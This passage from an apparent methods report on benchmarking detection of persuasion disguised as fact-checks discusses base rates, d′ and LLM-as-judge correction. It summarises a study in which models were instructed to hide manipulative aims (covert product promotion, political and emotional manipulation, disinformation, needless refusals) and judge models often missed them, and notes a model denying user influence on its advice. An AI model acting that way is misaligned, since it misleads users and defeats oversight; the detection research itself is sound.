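A single summary measure can be misleading. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), one of the aids tested, a gauge of how biased an article was, improved human readers' F1 but had no detectable effect on their d′. Researchers should also publish the hit and false alarm rates. If either rate is 0 or 100 percent, they need a correction to keep d′ from being infinite. Basta and colleagues used a common one, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by.

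### When disguised fact-checks are rare

A model with a high d′ can still be wrong about most of the pages it flags if persuasion disguised as fact-checking is rare. Suppose it makes up 1 percent of 10,000 pages, though nobody seems to have measured the real share. A model with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate would flag 90 of the 100 disguised pages, but also 495 of the 9,900 others. Its precision would be 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent.

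If the false positive rate were 0.5 percent, the model would wrongly flag about 50 pages, and precision would rise to about 65 percent. The table shows the same two models at other base rates.

| Share of pages that are disguised fact-checks | Precision with 5% false positives | Precision with 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86% | 98% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

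The first row is for the matched sets, where four of the 16 texts are disguised fact-checks. If disguised fact-checks are much rarer on the web, a model with 86 percent precision on the benchmark could have a precision of 15 percent or less there.

Small false positive rates are also hard to prove. If a model flags none of 600 independent honest texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A benchmark that makes claims about open-web use therefore needs many more genuine fact-checks than the matched sets can provide.

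### Hidden intentions in chatbot answers

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) show how this problem affects real detectors. They tested whether software can detect "hidden intentions", which are covert aims in a chatbot's answers that can steer users' beliefs or actions. They only tested answers written by language models, so the study doesn't measure how well detectors recognize web articles that disguise persuasion as fact-checking or debunking.

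They defined ten categories:

- strategic vagueness;
- authority bias, such as invented credentials;
- safetyism, or needless refusals and moralising;
- simulated consensus ("most people think...");
- unsafe coding practices;
- commercial manipulation;
- political manipulation;
- selective personalisation, which reinforces what users already believe;
- emotional manipulation;
- disinformation and bias.

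For each category, the researchers tested whether the behaviour occurs in real systems by giving three publicly available models five prompts likely to produce it. Each model produced at least one example, but they did not try to estimate how common such answers are.

The main test used Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, which were instructed to misbehave only on certain topics. In the commercial category, for example, one set-up promoted Mercedes when a user asked about cars, and another promoted Lenovo when a user asked about laptops. The resulting dataset has 4,000 prompts with answers, 400 per category, and about half of the answers have a hidden intention. Three people checked 40 answers in each category, and their majority verdict matched the intended label 87.5 to 100 percent of the time.

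The researchers first trained conventional classifiers on numerical representations of the text. The classifiers did very well on familiar topics, but F1 fell below 0.15 for several categories when the same kind of manipulation appeared on a new topic. They also flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones.

They then used ten language models as judges, and later added GPT-5.4. Each judge received either a definition of the category in question or only a general request to look for manipulation. These are average results for four of them:

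| Judge | Missed, with definition | False alarms, with definition | Missed, general request | False alarms, general request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

With the general request, o3 missed half of the manipulative answers. Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. When three of the judges received all ten definitions at once, their F1 scores were better than with the general request but worse than with only the relevant definition.

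Commercial manipulation, the category closest to Fennmoor's article, was an exception. GPT-5.4 missed 51 percent of these answers when it had the definition but only 13.5 percent with the general request, while its false alarms rose from 17.5 to 26.5 percent. Its d′ was 0.91 with the definition and 1.73 without it, so the more specific question made it worse at distinguishing the advertising. Perhaps the definition led it to look for signs of sponsorship that an answer praising a Mercedes doesn't contain.

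Srivastav and colleagues then calculated precision at lower base rates. With the definition of safetyism, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 82 percent when half the answers contained safetyism. If only 5 percent did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18 percent. With the general request, average error rates at a base rate of 1 percent would give a precision of about 14 percent for o3 and 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.

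The researchers conclude that detection is fundamentally difficult. The arithmetic applies to any detector, but these error rates come from particular models, all of which now have successors. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct, since an answer could contain a hidden intention other than the one it was labeled with. But the manipulation was overt and took place in a single answer, which should have made it easier to spot.

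### Does the answer name the right interest?

A model might label "Tap water myths, debunked" an advertisement only because the article appeals to fear. The label would be correct, but the model would probably also apply it to an honest fact-check with an alarming subject. An answer to the direct question should therefore get full credit only if it names Fennmoor or its parent company, includes the fact that the company sells filters, and quotes the words that show the company's involvement.

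Asking for a name and a quotation should also make grading more reliable than asking for a general explanation. Basta and colleagues had three people code the models' replies. Their agreement was 0.907 out of 1 on whether a model had given way to the user, but only 0.472 on the models' explanations. Part of the disagreement came from an unclear question, which led some models to explain the wrong message. Without those explanations, agreement rose to 0.630.

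Even a correct explanation may not describe what produced the answer. When Ministral 8B wrongly gave way to a user who simply insisted or claimed authority, it denied the user's influence in 30.5 percent of cases. A stated reason shows that the model can identify the interest, but the change in its advice is needed to tell whether the interest affected its judgment.

### Using a model as the judge

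People can't easily grade tens of thousands of summaries, so researchers will probably use another language model to grade them, and it needs a simple task. Chen and colleagues told their judge model exactly what was false in each premise, so it only had to check whether the response dealt with the error. On 200 responses, it agreed with people 93.5 percent of the time with two grades (corrected or not corrected) and 86 percent of the time with four. Most of the disagreements on the four-grade scale were between the two middle grades.

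For Fennmoor's article, the judge could answer "Does this summary say that a filter company paid for the article?" The question should be the same for every version of the article, and the judge shouldn't be told which version the model read. The judge in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* also wasn't told the experimental condition.

Researchers can correct for a judge's remaining mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old formula from medical testing:

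corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity here (not d′) is the share of summaries mentioning the sponsor in which the judge finds the mention, and specificity is the share of other summaries in which it finds none. If sensitivity is 90 percent, specificity is 70 percent, and the judge finds a mention in 60 percent of all summaries, the corrected rate of mentions is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50 percent.

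To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to grade a sample of the same summaries. If they grade 100 with a mention and 100 without, the 50 percent estimate in this example has a margin of error of about 9 points, no matter how many more summaries the judge grades.

Using one model's sample to correct another's scores is risky, because a judge may grade some models' answers less accurately than others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison of the two models, using the same correction for both produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

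### Confidence, wording and repeated runs

A benchmark should ask for a probability as well as a verdict, because a model's confidence can contain information that its yes-or-no answers lack. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot in which four commercial models judged whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. No model labelled more than 16 percent of the AI-written messages as AI under any of the five prompts tested. Claude Opus 4.6's threshold for answering "AI" was far too high, but its confidence ratings still separated the two kinds of message fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt (0.5 is chance).

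These probabilities should also be calibrated: of the texts a model gives an 80 percent chance of being disguised fact-checks, about 80 percent should be. But calibration on the benchmark won't carry over to the web. If a quarter of the benchmark's texts are disguised fact-checks, an 80 percent probability means the evidence favours that answer by 12 to 1. If only 1 percent of texts on the web are, the same evidence justifies a probability of about 11 percent.

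Telling a model the true base rate may not make it adjust its answers by the right amount. When Laubrock tried this with six open models, the versions trained only to predict text adjusted too little, while most of the versions trained as assistants adjusted too much. Researchers can instead adjust the answers for the base rate themselves.

Small changes in wording can also change the result completely. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding about thirty tokens to the user's prompt removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all 12 models tested. Researchers should therefore choose several natural wordings for each task before they see any results, and publish the score for each. If they try 20 wordings and publish only the best score, that score will reflect their own skill at writing prompts.

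Evaluators should also run each text more than once. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of mentioning the sponsor in each summary would mention it in all of five runs only 59 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues' two figures for GPT-5.1 show how much an average can differ from an all-or-nothing score, so a report should include both and label them clearly.

### People and margins of error

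For a fair human baseline, researchers should score people by the same rules as the model and give them any documents it can look up. Researchers can't copy the model's procedure exactly, because a model starts each conversation afresh but people remember what they have read. Each person should therefore see only one version from a matched set, and each of the three tasks should have different participants. The graders shouldn't know which summaries came from people.

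The choice of score also affects how the model compares with people. In a separate experiment, people judging the German chat messages reached an AUC of 0.82, which is within Claude Opus 4.6's range. Using the model's yes-or-no answers for the comparison would have made the model look far worse than people.

The 16 texts in a matched set aren't independent. For example, a model whose training covered water filters well may do well on every text in a set about them. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90 percent of 240 disguised fact-checks, four from each of 60 sets. If the texts were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. If the model always got all four in a set right or all four wrong, there would be only 60 independent results, and the margin would be about 8 points.

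Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap. They draw 60 sets at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores form the confidence interval. Basta and colleagues resampled whole questions 2,000 times, and Laubrock likewise kept each human text together with the AI texts derived from it. To compare two models, researchers should use the same draws for both.

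Running the same texts more times won't make up for too few sets of texts, but the number of answers still affects the margin of error. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources while ignoring the unreliable one. When the sources were the *New York Times* and Reddit, Reddit influenced 79.3 percent of GPT-4o's 600 summaries, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. It influenced 63.3 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 150 summaries, with a margin of 7.7 points.

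### What a report should publish

- Separate results for the direct question, the summary and the change in advice, for each kind of disclosure.
- Hit and false alarm rates, with genuine fact-checks counted separately, along with d′ and the bias.
- Precision at several assumed base rates.
- How often the model named the right company and what it gains.
- The change in the model's acceptance of accurate claims.
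- Every prompt, the number of runs, and both average and all-runs scores.
- The judge's agreement with people for each model, and the scores before and after correction.
- Human results under the same conditions.
- Confidence intervals that treat each matched set as one unit.
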